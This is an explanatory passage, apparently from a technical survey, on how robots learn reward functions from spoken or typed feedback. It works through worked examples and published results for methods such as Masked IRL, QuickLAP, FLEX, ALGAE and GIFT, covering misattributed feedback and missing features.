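The simplest way to use the mask would be to set every other input to zero. Hwang and colleagues add a penalty during training instead. They take a moment from a demonstration, add random noise to one input that the mask marks as irrelevant, and measure how much the reward changes. If moving the person's position by a random amount changes the reward by 0.15, the penalty is 0.15. The network minimises

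total loss = demonstration loss + λ × average change in reward from noise in irrelevant inputs

where the demonstration loss is low when the reward makes the demonstrated routes probable, and λ here sets how strictly the network must ignore the marked inputs.

Zeroing an input removes its information, so if the mask wrongly leaves out the laptop, the robot can't learn about laptops from any number of demonstrations. With the penalty, the network can still use the laptop's position if the demonstrations support this strongly enough. Like Yang and colleagues' method, this produces a network rather than a list of weights a person could read.

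Hwang and colleagues tested the penalty on their simulated users by counting how often the learned reward picked the better of two unseen routes. With clear instructions, the method did as well as, or up to 15% better than, a network that received the words only as an extra input. That network needed about 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. Zeroing worked well with perfect masks but badly with masks from the language model, especially when there were more demonstrations.

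### How well did the clarification work?

To test ambiguous remarks, they used six simple preferences: close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. They left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). The 76% accuracy of the completed remarks counts a case as correct if any of the returned readings was right. The clarification also improved the masks:

| Instruction | Marked inputs that really mattered | Inputs that mattered and were marked |
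|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 53% | 91% |
| Clarified from the demonstration | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

When a remark is ambiguous, the language model marks too many inputs as relevant, which is a cautious response to "stay away". Clarification removes many of the irrelevant inputs, but when it picks the wrong object it also removes an input that mattered, so the second column falls slightly. Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the marked inputs were irrelevant.

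On new preferences, the full method picked the better route 21.4% more often than the network that took the ambiguous words as an extra input. This probably overstates what a household robot would achieve, because Hwang and colleagues ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate run, which they could identify only because they knew the right answers.

They also had two experts guide a real arm through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. When the robot chose a route with the learned reward, its loss compared with the best available route was 44.8% lower than with the network without masks, and 59.4% lower with perfect masks. The real demonstrations were less exact than the simulated ones, so it is encouraging that the penalty still helped. However, they used the real arm to compare masking methods and tested ambiguous remarks only in simulation.

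QuickLAP gets both a choice of features and an amount from the words, while *Masked IRL* and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* get only the choice. Using only the choice avoids asking a language model for numbers, but the person has to demonstrate a route instead of nudging one.

Using a physical correction to interpret the words still counts the same evidence twice. *Masked IRL* uses the demonstration first to work out what "stay away" means and then to train the reward under that meaning. Suppose the person meant the laptop, but swung wide of the table only because a chair stood in the way. The language model may complete the remark as "Stay away from the table". The demonstration then fits that reading, and the network learns to ignore the laptop.

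## How often is feedback tied to the wrong feature, and what does that cost?

If a person says "stay away," meaning from a laptop, and the robot thinks they mean the table, it ties the feedback to the wrong feature and learns to ignore the laptop. In published tests, systems misread between about 15% and 30% of remarks, although each test counts something different. The overall error rate matters less than which features the errors affect. Errors spread across many features do little harm to any one of them, but repeated errors on the same feature give it the wrong weight no matter how much feedback the person gives.

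### Five ways to misread a remark

| Error | Remark | What the learner does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong kind of feedback | "Spilled coffee is awful", after a clean run | Treats it as criticism of the run | Marks down a route that the person liked |
| Wrong object | "Not so close to that", about the laptop | Raises the weight on distance to the table | Still passes the laptop |
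| Related but different feature | "That took ages", after a detour round a chair | Raises the weight on speed | Rushes along the same detour |
| Wrong sign | "You can't be too far from the laptop" | Lowers the weight on distance | Moves closer |
| Wrong scope | "I don't want drinks near my laptop" | Applies this to that one laptop | Carries coffee over a tablet |

If the learner mistakes one kind of feedback for another, it can tie the feedback to the wrong features. Suppose a literal learner like that of Sumers and colleagues plays the game with objects A and B, and both weights start at zero. It collects three As and one B, and the teacher types "B is bad", with a sentiment of −16. If the learner reads this as a description, it lowers the weight on B to about −15.7 and leaves the weight on A unchanged. If it reads it as criticism of the run, it lowers the weight on A to −18.6 and the weight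 on B to only −6.2, so it avoids A more strongly than B, even though the teacher complained only about B.

Tying feedback to the wrong feature does more harm if the learner also lowers the weight of every feature the person didn't mention, as the pragmatic learner does. If the teacher types "A is good" but the learner applies the praise to B, B's weight rises to about 16.7 and A's falls to about −29.4, the reverse of the correct result.

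Designers can rule out many sign errors in advance. Abi Nader and colleagues define each driving feature so that it is 1 in good situations and falls towards 0 in bad ones. All the true weights in their driving tests are therefore positive, and the language model mostly has to judge how much more a driver cares about something. This works for traffic cones because everyone wants to avoid them. It works less well for speed, because the feature is highest at a fixed target and some passengers would prefer a different speed. Systems that match a remark to the most similar stored phrase can still get the sign wrong, and one of them treated "Stay further away from the pineapple" as a request to move closer.

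Scope is harder to get right because feedback often doesn't specify it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* includes a simulated test where the robot's only fault was a feature that covered too few objects. On a scale where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst, a system that could only add features scored 0.59, while the paper's system, FLEX, which can broaden a feature, scored 0.91. FLEX scored at least 0.99 in the other six scenarios. In the user study, 12 people rated FLEX higher than the add-only system for understanding what they meant and for avoiding unintended consequences.

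FLEX relies on a language model's common sense to decide how broadly to apply a remark, and the researchers warn that this fails for personal or unusual preferences. For example, someone may worry about a laptop only because it belongs to their employer, and not care about their own old phone. A robot that extends a remark about the laptop to all electronics will then make pointless detours, and the person may never find out why.

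### What the published rates measure

No common benchmark measures how often a learner identifies the feature a speaker meant. Each study tests one step, using its own feedback remarks and its own definition of success. Some test a related skill instead. For example, Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025), in *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots*, tested only whether a system detects that an instruction is unclear.

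| Researchers | What counts as correct | Score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumers and colleagues | Labelling a remark as evaluation, instruction or description | 0.86 (weighted F1) | – |
| Lin and colleagues | Picking the flight that the customer wanted from three | 74% | 33% |
| Yang and colleagues | Matching a sentence to the direction of a change, in two simulations | 84.9% and 82.9% | 50% |
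| Hwang and colleagues | Filling in the object or direction that a remark left out | 76% | About 42% |
| Davila and colleagues | Deciding whether an instruction is ambiguous, with two language models | 82.5% and 70% | 50% |

The 0.86 is a weighted F1 score. For each kind of remark, F1 combines the share of the classifier's labels that were right with the share of such remarks that it found. The weighted version averages these scores according to how common each kind is, so a rare kind has little effect on the average. If instructions made up 6% of the labelled remarks, the classifier could miss every one and still reach 0.86 by scoring about 0.915 on the rest. The score also doesn't include mistakes in finding the target features, which Sumers and colleagues did with a list of synonyms.

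The 74% measures how often Lin and colleagues' base listener found the right flight. Even when the listener finds the right flight, the learner can misunderstand why the customer wanted it, for example by crediting the $400 price of a JetBlue flight instead of the airline. To estimate how much the misread rounds hurt learning, the researchers had the learner skip every round in which the listener picked the wrong flight. Its lead over the reward-only learner after six remarks grew from two percentage points to six. A real learner couldn't skip these rounds, since it doesn't know which ones it has misread.

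Yang and colleagues' test checks only whether the sentence and the change from one run to the other point in broadly the same direction, so random guessing would pass half the time. If the arm moved away from both a cube and a bottle, a model that confused the two objects would still pass on "move farther from the bottle". There were also few features to confuse, five in one simulation and three in the other. The scores depended on adjusting the language model to the task. When the researchers trained only the part that reads the robot's movements, accuracy was 76.3% and 73.4%.

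Hwang and colleagues come closest to measuring how often feedback is tied to the wrong feature, because their language model has to decide what the person was talking about. "Stay close" could refer to any of three objects and "Table" to either of two directions, so a random guess would be right about 42% of the time. Their experiment on a real arm also gives a rough estimate of the effect of wrong masks. The robot's loss from choosing worse routes was about 36% higher with the language model's masks than with perfect ones, although the instructions were clear.

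All of these scores come from models that are at least a generation old, and stronger ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But small error rates compound when a learner must get several things right. If it identifies the kind of feedback, the object and the direction correctly 90% of the time each, and the mistakes are independent, it interprets only about 73% of remarks correctly.

### Why more remarks don't help

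Random errors, such as a sentiment scorer rating "good" a little too high one day and a little too low the next, average out as evidence accumulates. Errors from tying feedback to the wrong feature often don't, because the same words in the same room tend to mislead a model in the same way.

Suppose A is worth +10 and B is worth −5, and each remark states the value of its object exactly. The learner credits 20% of the remarks about A to B, and makes no other mistakes. After 100 remarks about each object, it has credited 120 remarks to B, of which 100 have a value of −5 and 20 have a value of +10. B's estimate is

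(100 × −5 + 20 × 10) / 120 = −2.5

The estimate is only half as negative as it should be, but it has the right sign. Now suppose that the person talks about A five times as often as about B. For 100 remarks about B there are 500 about A, and the learner credits 100 of those to B:

(100 × −5 + 100 × 10) / 200 = +2.5

The learner now seeks out an object that the person dislikes, although four fifths of the remarks about A, and every remark about B, were tied to the right feature. With a 20% error rate, the sign of B's weight flips once the person mentions A more than two and a half times as often as B. Such imbalances are realistic, since teachers in the chat game described what was good much more often than what was bad.

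With more data, the learner becomes nearly certain of the wrong value. In the case with equal mentions, the values credited to B have a standard deviation of about 5.6. After 12 of them, the standard error of the average is about 1.6, so the true value of −5 is about one and a half standard errors from the estimate of −2.5, and a sensible learner would still consider it possible. After 1,200, the standard error is about 0.16, and the true value is about 15 standard errors away.

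Errors do much less harm when they are scattered. If the learner spread the same 20% evenly over eight other features, B would receive only 2.5 stray remarks for every 100 about A. If A and B were mentioned equally often, B's estimate would be about −4.6, ignoring stray remarks about the other features. So an overall error rate doesn't show how much damage to expect unless researchers also report which features get confused with which. None of the scores in the table includes that information.

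### A puddle that the driver never mentioned

A single wrong mask can do more damage than a misleading push. Recall the driver who steers away from a cone and towards a puddle, which raises the cone feature by 0.5 and lowers the puddle feature by 0.4. The driver says "stay away from the cones". This time the language model wrongly picks the puddle, with high confidence. In QuickLAP's formula, the puddle then has μ = 1, σ² = 0.1 and Λ = 1, and the cone has μ = 0, σ² = 10 and Λ = 100:

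puddle: (0.1 × −0.4 + 1) / (1 × 0.1 + 1) = 0.96 / 1.1 ≈ +0.87

cone: (10 × 0.5 + 0) / (100 × 10 + 1) = 5 / 1001 ≈ +0.005

The car has learned to avoid puddles, even though the driver had just steered towards them, and has learned almost nothing about cones. High confidence in the words outweighed the driver's push in the other direction. QuickLAP's limit on shifts doesn't prevent the mistake because it compares only sizes, so here it allows a shift of up to 2.0 even in the opposite direction to the push.

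Suppose the driver really wanted the cone weight to rise by 1 and the puddle weight to stay the same. Adding up the squared errors of the two weights gives:

| Update | Cone | Puddle | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push alone | +0.50 | −0.40 | 0.41 |
| Push and words, cone selected | +0.95 | −0.004 | 0.002 |
| Push and words, puddle selected | +0.005 | +0.87 | 1.75 |

Words help a lot when the language model selects the right feature, but selecting the wrong one is about four times as bad as ignoring the words. With these numbers, the car would do better without the words if the model picked the wrong object more than about 23% of the time. That threshold depends on μ and σ², but it is uncomfortably close to the 24% of deliberately vague remarks that Hwang and colleagues' language model failed to complete correctly.

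### Telling the language model about the scene

The simplest remedy is to give the language model context along with the remark. Abi Nader and colleagues tested the effect of removing that context in an appendix on their "no-context" baseline, in which the model received the remark but not the changes that the push had caused or the car's current weights. The model could not identify what remarks such as "Careful!" and "Stay Away!" referred to, and the learned weights were further from the true ones than QuickLAP's in both the driving and the robot-arm simulations.

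This is good evidence that context matters, but the researchers present the result as graphs of the error in the weights, so it doesn't show how often feedback is tied to the wrong feature. They also removed two kinds of information together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Context narrows the possible meanings of feedback but doesn't always settle them. Ngui and colleagues point out that a single correction changes many features. If a driver swerves away from a cone with a parked car beside it, the distances to both increase, so "stay away" could refer to the cone or the car.

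### Confidence in the shift and confidence in the mask

QuickLAP's confidence scores limit only part of the damage. Suppose the language model still picks the puddle, but with low confidence, so that σ² is 10 for both features. The puddle weight then changes by (10 × −0.4 + 1) / 11, or −0.27, because the push outweighs the mistaken inference about avoiding puddles. But the cone weight still rises by only 0.005, because the mask is either 0 or 1, with no confidence attached, and the weight of an excluded feature barely changes. The total squared error is 1.06, lower than before but still more than twice that of the push alone.

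A learner can also attach confidence to the mask. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a method that has GPT-5.2 label each feature as relevant or irrelevant several times. The more confident GPT-5.2 is that a feature is irrelevant, the more tightly the learner's prior holds that feature's weight near zero. The same idea would fit into QuickLAP's formula. If three of ten answers included the cone, setting its mask value to 0.3 would lower Λ from 100 to about 3.2, and the push would raise the cone weight by 0.15 instead of 0.005.

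Hwang and colleagues provide the best evidence for softer masks. Their network needed up to 33% more demonstrations to perform equally well when they deleted the inputs that the language model marked as irrelevant than when they penalised the network for reacting to those inputs.

None of this helps if the model is consistently wrong. If it misreads the scene and all ten answers leave out the cone, the learner will treat their agreement as certainty. Abi Nader and colleagues suggest that future work deliberately alter the confidence scores to test how much QuickLAP depends on their accuracy.

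### Keeping several readings

A learner can give each possible reading of a remark a probability and let later evidence shift it, instead of choosing one reading at once. In the example with A and B, suppose a remark with a value of +10 arrives and the learner's best guess is that it concerns B. If the person mentions both objects equally often, one in six of the remarks the learner would credit to B is really about A. Suppose the learner already estimates A at +10 and B at −5, and expects remarks to vary around these values with a standard deviation of 5. A value of +10 is then about 90 times as likely for A as for B. Bayes' rule raises the probability that the remark concerned A from 17% to about 95%, so the remark hardly changes B's weight.

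This depends on having clear evidence about each object, such as remarks made while the person points at it. Without that evidence, the learner could just as easily settle on swapped values. The same method also makes the learner slow to notice a real change of mind. If the person starts to like B, the learner will at first attribute the praise to A.

The flight learner already adds up the evidence over all the flights on the list, yet skipping the misread rounds still improved it by four points. This is probably because the listener sometimes gave the right flight very little probability, and adding up over the flights can't make up for that.

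Another approach is to test an interpretation before relying on it. Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, treat what the user wants as a set of hidden requirements, and warn that misreading a remark can lead an agent to rule out valid solutions. Their method, TRACE, adopts a new requirement only if the feedback doesn't contradict it over repeated tests. When told "stay away", the coffee robot would keep clear of the table for a few trips and drop that interpretation if the complaints continued.

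One version of TRACE also uses feedback that names a requirement the agent has missed. The number of tries it needs depends on K/p, where K is the number of hidden requirements and p is the minimum probability that an informative remark lets the agent identify a missing one. With five requirements and a p of one in four, K/p is 20. On a task called RecMovie, this version succeeded 73% of the time when it could try 20 outputs and 86% when it could try 60. Methods that only prompted a language model with the same feedback scored at most 42% and 48%. These results measure the whole system, so they don't show how much of the gain came from repeated testing. Repeated tries are also easier on a screen than in a study where each wrong guess means moving the coffee past the laptop again.

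### Knowing when to ask

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses labelled examples to decide when a system is too unsure to act. In the surgical study, five prompts to a language model each rate an instruction from 0 (clear) to 10 (very ambiguous), looking for different problems, such as vague wording or a risk to the patient. The system then measures how unusual the instruction would be as a member of each class:

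unusualness = |average rating − average for that class| + 0.5 × variance of the five ratings

Suppose the ratings for "Adjust the position slightly and proceed" are 8, 7, 9, 6 and 7, with an average of 7.4 and a variance of 1.3. If clear instructions average 3 and ambiguous ones average 7, the instruction scores 5.05 as a clear one and 1.05 as an ambiguous one. The system compares each score with those of the labelled examples. If none of 20 clear examples scores 5.05 or higher, the p-value for "clear" is 1/21, or about 0.05, which is below the chosen limit of 0.1, so the system rejects "clear". The system can ask the surgeon to explain if it keeps only "ambiguous", or if it rejects both classes or neither.

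With Gemma 3, the system caught 17 of 20 ambiguous instructions and correctly passed 16 of 20 clear ones, for an overall accuracy of 82.5%. With Llama 3.2, it caught 16 of the ambiguous instructions and correctly passed 12 of the clear ones. Each model caught only three of the five instructions whose ambiguity could endanger a patient. These numbers are rough because the test set has only 40 instructions. They may also be too high, because there are also 40 labelled examples, which could be the same instructions.

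For reward learning, a conformal system could instead keep every feature that a remark might plausibly be about, and ask when more than one remains. The list could then be guaranteed to include the right feature at least 90% of the time, provided that new remarks resemble the labelled ones. That rate is an average over all remarks, so if a tenth of someone's remarks concern the laptop, the system could misread every one of them and still meet the guarantee. This is the kind of repeated error that gives a weight the wrong sign.

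### Showing people what the robot has learned

A teacher who sees "You like B" on the screen can spot the error in seconds, however confident the learner is, while thousands of remarks would only reinforce it. The raw weights are much less helpful, since few people could tell whether 0.87 is a reasonable weight for puddles.

In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) store what people say to a mobile robot as rules in ordinary language, which users can read and change. Each rule records where it applies, such as the type of room, the lighting, the objects nearby and whether people are present. Users can therefore see when a rule is applied in the wrong place, for example when a remark about the kitchen governs the bedroom.

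A correct rule doesn't guarantee correct weights. One language model writes the rules and another turns them into weights for the current scene, so a user could approve "keep drinks away from the laptop" and still get a robot that goes past it. The coffee robot could help the user catch this by stating the trade-off, "I'll take up to ten extra seconds to keep your coffee one metre farther from the laptop." That sentence comes directly from the ratio of the two weights, so a mistake at any earlier step would show up in it. Someone with dozens of these sentences to check would probably stop reading them, so the robot should show one only when a remark has just changed it or when the change reverses a sign.

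## What can a learner do when none of its features matches the words?

A robot that ties "stay away" to the table instead of the laptop at least has a laptop feature it could have chosen. Suppose instead that the coffee robot tracks only its speed and the height of the cup, and someone says "don't spill coffee on my laptop". The robot carries the cup at 1 m/s and 20 cm above the table whether it goes past the laptop or around it. Both routes have the same feature values, so they get the same score under any weights, and no weight update can make the robot prefer the longer route.

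Suppose a person objects when a robot carries a cup over a laptop, and none of the robot's features describes where the cup is relative to the laptop. The robot can still change its weights, but this does harm. If it attributes the complaint to speed, because slower cups spill less, it will move slowly over the keyboard and also in rooms with no laptop. Another complaint will slow it down further. If it attributes the complaint to height, it will carry the cup lower but still above the keyboard. To do better, the learner must first detect that its features don't cover the complaint.

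### Noticing that nothing fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues studied this problem with physical corrections in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018). In their example, a woman pushes a robot arm holding a cup away from her body, but the arm has no feature for distance to people. Her push also changes the cup's distance to the table, so an ordinary learner infers that she wants the cup closer to the table.

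Wasted effort gives the mistake away, since someone who wanted the cup lower would simply have pushed down. The learner compares the actual push, u, with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here ‖u‖² is the squared strength of the push and k is the number of independent directions it can have. β̂ is an estimate, from a single push, of β, the reliability number in the exponential choice rule.

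Suppose k is 2 and someone pushes the cup off the laptop with 3 units of force sideways and, by accident, 1 unit down. Only the downward part changes a feature in the robot's model, so ‖u‖² is 10, ‖u*‖² is 1, and β̂ is 2/18, or about 0.11. Someone who really wants the cup lower might push 1 unit down and 0.2 sideways, which gives a β̂ of 25.

The learner then turns β̂ into a probability, p, that the push was about a known feature, by comparing it with earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. The update is roughly

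w_new = w_old + α × p × ΔΦ

When p is 1, this is the ordinary push rule. When p is 0, the weights stay as they are.

Twelve people tested this on a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot had no feature for the fault, the new rule brought its behaviour significantly closer to the target than the ordinary rule did (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two rules did equally well. People also reported less unintended learning with the new rule. They didn't rate the robot significantly better at understanding them, which makes sense because it had only learned to ignore pushes that its features couldn't account for.

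Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extend the test to demonstrations in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. They compute a joint posterior over the weights and β. If the most probable β is low for every set of weights, the robot can stop and ask, or discard the input.

Checking whether any weights explain a person's input can fail to reveal a missing feature. Twelve people showed a robot how to carry a cup while keeping it away from their bodies, but the robot's features covered only efficiency, the table and the laptop. From one starting position, no weights explained the demonstrations, as expected. From another, some demonstrations also happened to stay clear of the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that those people wanted to protect the laptop.

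The check can also raise a false alarm. When people showed the robot how to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the robot's feature favoured dropping straight to the tabletop. A single sensible demonstration looked careless as a result, although the robot could identify the right feature from all 12 together. Bobu and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. They also expect gaps to be harder to detect in robots with richer feature sets, because some combination of weights will usually explain any single correction.

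A remark has no force to measure, but a learner can run a similar check on the person's requests. Every pair of weights on speed and height gives a probability of 0.5 that the person will ask for the long way round, so the probability of ten requests in ten trips is about 1 in 1,000. Under a rival model with an unknown feature that predicts each request with probability 0.9, it is about 35%. This check is slow, because two requests in two trips are only about three times as likely under the rival. The learner can notice the missing feature much faster by reading the remark, since the word "laptop" is in the remark but not on the list.

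### Where does the new feature come from?

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues have the person teach the missing feature by hand, an idea that *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced. The person holds the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The robot assumes that the feature's value falls steadily along this movement, so a path of 20 positions gives it 190 ordered pairs to learn from. The person doesn't have to assign a number to each position, which people do unreliably. In an online study with a simulated arm, non-experts taught useful features this way. But the person has to guide the arm several times, and some features, such as slowing down near objects, are harder to demonstrate this way than distance.

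ALGAE, a system from Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, gets the feature from a language model instead. It works in a loop:

1. Learn weights for the current features from the person's demonstrations, and plan the best route under those weights. At the start, the only feature is distance to the goal.
2. Compare this route with a demonstration, and stop if the two are close enough.
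3. Otherwise, show both routes to GPT-4o, which names one feature that explains the difference and writes code to measure it.
4. Add the feature to the list and return to step 1.

The researchers scored the resulting behaviour from 0 (the worst possible route) to 1 (the best). ALGAE scored 0.99 to 1.00 in small mazes with a stove, lava or water. With a simulated arm carrying coffee, it scored 0.90 to 0.93 when the missing feature was distance to the laptop, but only 0.53 to 0.66 when it was distance to a person. A language model that proposed features and weights together, without any demonstrations, scored about the same on that last task (0.53 to 0.67).

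ALGAE's loop depends on a stopping test that a real robot wouldn't have. The researchers decided whether a route was close enough by measuring it with the true features, including the one the robot was missing. In a home, a person would have to judge the route, and they could then say what was wrong with it.

### Add, generalise, mask

FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, starts from that remark. It uses GPT-4o to make up to three changes to the feature list. For the coffee robot, they might go like this:

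| Step | Feature list afterwards |
|---|---|
| Before the remark | Speed, height |
| Add | Speed, height, distance to the laptop |
| Generalise | Speed, height, distance to electronics |
| Mask | Speed, distance to electronics |

The language model checks whether the existing features cover the remark. If they don't, it proposes one new feature and writes the code for it.

To generalise, the model writes the intention behind the remark in a sentence or two and checks each feature against it. It can broaden a feature only to a property listed in the scene description. In the coffee scenes, the laptop is rectangular, metal and electronic, and the phone is lightweight, metal and electronic. "Metal" would also cover both devices, but a robot that used it would avoid spoons too, so the model has to infer from the intention that the danger is to electronics.

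To mask features, the model decides one at a time whether the robot still needs each of them. Asking about each feature separately gave more consistent answers than asking about the whole list at once. Masking comes last so that the model judges the features in their final form.

Masking is also the riskiest step for unstated preferences. The model receives the instruction and past corrections, but someone who likes the cup carried low may never have said so, because the robot was already doing it. If the model drops height from the list, the robot loses that preference even though nobody complained about it.

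### "Stay even further away"

FLEX learns the weights from demonstrations, so it models the probability of a remark as depending on the person's and the robot's feature lists, but not on how much each feature matters.

FLEX uses language to add features and demonstrations to set their weights. This suits "don't spill coffee on my laptop", which names a concern but gives no amount. It works less well for "stay even further away from the laptop", because the laptop is already on the feature list and FLEX doesn't use the request for more distance. Suppose the robot's ratio of distance weight w_d to time weight w_t is 8 and it passes the laptop at 0.5 m in 8 s, while the person would prefer 0.7 m in 10 s. The extra 0.2 m is worth the extra 2 s only if the ratio is above 10. The remark shows that the ratio should rise, but FLEX will leave it at 8 until someone provides a demonstration that supports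 a different value. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

Sometimes changing a feature's weight doesn't help either. The sample code that FLEX gives the language model for a distance feature counts only the time the arm spends within 0.4 of an object. If the new feature copies this and the unit is the metre, a cup at 0.5 m and a cup at 0.7 m both score zero, so no weight can make the robot move the cup farther away. The robot would have to increase the 0.4 limit in the feature's code.

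A learner could combine weight updates with edits to its feature list. FLEX already checks whether the list covers a remark. If it does, the learner could treat the remark as a comparative correction and update the weights; otherwise, it could edit the list first. If the check is wrong, the learner could make the wrong kind of change, such as lowering the weight on speed in response to "don't spill coffee on my laptop."

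A person still has to give the demonstrations, and *Robots That Know What to Ask* describes a way to make them more useful. The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, which suggests that the person wasn't controlling them. It then explains in words which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that would clarify them. This can refine the weights of features already on the robot's list, but the robot can't detect variation in a feature that isn't on the list.

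### Seven scenarios and five corrections

FLEX's first test used a grid in which a robot had to avoid hot appliances or dangerous terrain. Each of the seven scenarios began with a different fault in the feature list. The comparison systems were ALGAE, a system that wrote a long list of features and masked the irrelevant ones, and a single prompt that asked the language model for a whole new list. The scores use the same scale from 0 to 1:

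| Changes the list needs | FLEX | ALGAE | Mask a long list | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

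The single prompt is the most informative comparison, because it could have made any of the changes. It scored 0.64 when the list needed only one new feature and 0.99 when it needed both an addition and a deletion, so a designer couldn't have predicted when it would work. Breaking the job into separate questions made the same language model much more consistent. However, the scenarios cover exactly the combinations of changes that FLEX can make, so they don't test other kinds of faults.

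In a separate check with 105 trials per step, the adding step went wrong 8.6% of the time, generalising 5.7% and masking 3.8%. If these errors were independent, at least one would occur in about 17% of remarks.

The second test was closer to ordinary use. A simulated arm carried coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball through five scenes, keeping its feature list from one scene to the next. In the coffee sequence, the user mistakenly thought the bowl mattered and said "Go near the bowl." A laptop then appeared, and the user asked the robot not to spill on it. In the third scene the bowl and the laptop overlapped, so the bowl feature pulled the cup towards the laptop until the user said "Wait, ignore the bowl now".

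In the fourth scene, a phone lies against the laptop. A robot with a feature for laptops but none for phones avoids both, and the user says, "Good, don't spill on my laptop." The praise is sincere but misleading. In the fifth scene, which has only the phone, the same robot carries the coffee over it.

FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it through all five scenes, while the other systems got worse as corrections accumulated. A system that can only add features never removes the bowl feature, and each extra feature adds a weight to learn from the same few demonstrations. If the bowl is next to the laptop in every demonstration, the learner can't tell which one the person was avoiding.

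In the study, 12 participants typed their own corrections in these tasks, using a different system for each task. FLEX scored significantly higher than ALGAE for understanding intent (p = 0.006), avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047) and task performance (p = 0.035). It scored significantly higher than the system that masked a long list only for understanding intent (p = 0.031). FLEX also had the highest average ratings for ease of use and collaboration, but those differences could be due to chance.

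The researchers assigned each participant a preference to teach and showed them the ideal route beside the robot's current one. Everyone watched a simulation because some of the comparison systems moved the arm erratically. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX still learned the right reward by the end of the sequence. This is good evidence that FLEX can handle the way people phrase corrections. But participants only had to notice that two routes differed, which is easier than working out what is wrong with a robot's behaviour without that comparison.

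### How far should "laptop" stretch?

A robot can also generalise without changing its features. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) keeps the learned reward fixed and maps new scenes onto ones from training. GPT-4o compares a person's demonstrations with routes from an ordinary planner and describes the intention behind the demonstrations, such as keeping liquids away from electronics that water could damage. When the robot later encounters a tablet, the language model decides whether the tablet plays the same role as the laptop did in training. If so, the reward function treats the tablet as a laptop, and otherwise it ignores the tablet.

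The stated intention matters because objects can be alike in many ways. A toothbrush is like a paintbrush in name and a broomstick is like one in shape, but someone packing art supplies would want modelling clay. Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects and measured how often it picked the route a person would prefer. It beat the next best method by 20% when the robot packed a backpack or filled a drawer, and by 7% when it carried a mug or swept round a spill. One of the weaker methods gave the same language model the same objects without the intention, and often missed objects that mattered.

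The intentions GIFT infers vary unpredictably in how general they are, and the system can't yet indicate when an inference is uncertain. If someone steers coffee round a laptop, the demonstration fits "protect the laptop", "protect electronics" and "protect valuables", which imply different treatment of a phone and a diamond ring. GIFT also makes all-or-nothing judgements, so an old calculator gets the same protection as the laptop.

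Broadening a feature can even leave the laptop less protected. FLEX's prompts tell the language model to average the distance over all objects of the relevant type. Suppose w_d is 10 and w_t is 1, and the room contains the laptop and three other gadgets, each as far from one of the coffee robot's routes as from the other. The longer route keeps the cup 0.4 m farther from the laptop but raises the average distance to electronics by only 0.1 m. That adds one point, while the three extra seconds subtract three, so the robot goes past the keyboard again. Raising w_d above 30 would change its choice here, but the robot would then make absurdly long detours in a room with only the laptop. Measuring the distance to the nearest device avoids the problem.

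Generalising across objects also leaves out what the robot is carrying. "Distance to electronics" applies equally to a plate of biscuits and a cup of coffee. Jain and colleagues' paired features, such as liquid near electronics, would avoid this, but they were unnecessary in FLEX's tests because the robot's load stayed the same within each sequence.

Common sense is mostly enough to answer these questions correctly when preferences are common, and researchers have tested common preferences, such as those about hot stoves, spilled coffee and fragile plates. In ALGAE's mazes, a language model given only the task and the scene scored between 0.72 and 0.90, so it could get much of the answer right without a demonstration. GIFT's packing tasks are a partial exception, because one test could call for art supplies and another for reading material from the same objects. Researchers have not tested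 any of the three systems with a user who wants something most people would not.

Chatbots have the same trouble with scope. When someone says "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", a language model with that sentence in its prompt tends to drop emojis from other messages too. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) reduced this overgeneralisation by 30% while following the feedback about as well as prompting did. GPT-4 wrote requests to which the feedback applies and similar requests to which it doesn't, and the model was trained to change its behaviour on the first set and keep its old behaviour on the second.

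The coffee robot could ask the person about such near misses. After "don't spill coffee on my laptop", a language model could list cases the remark doesn't quite cover, such as coffee near an old phone or an empty mug near the laptop, and the robot could choose the one whose answer would change its routes most often. If the person says that the old phone doesn't matter, the feature remains distance to the laptop.
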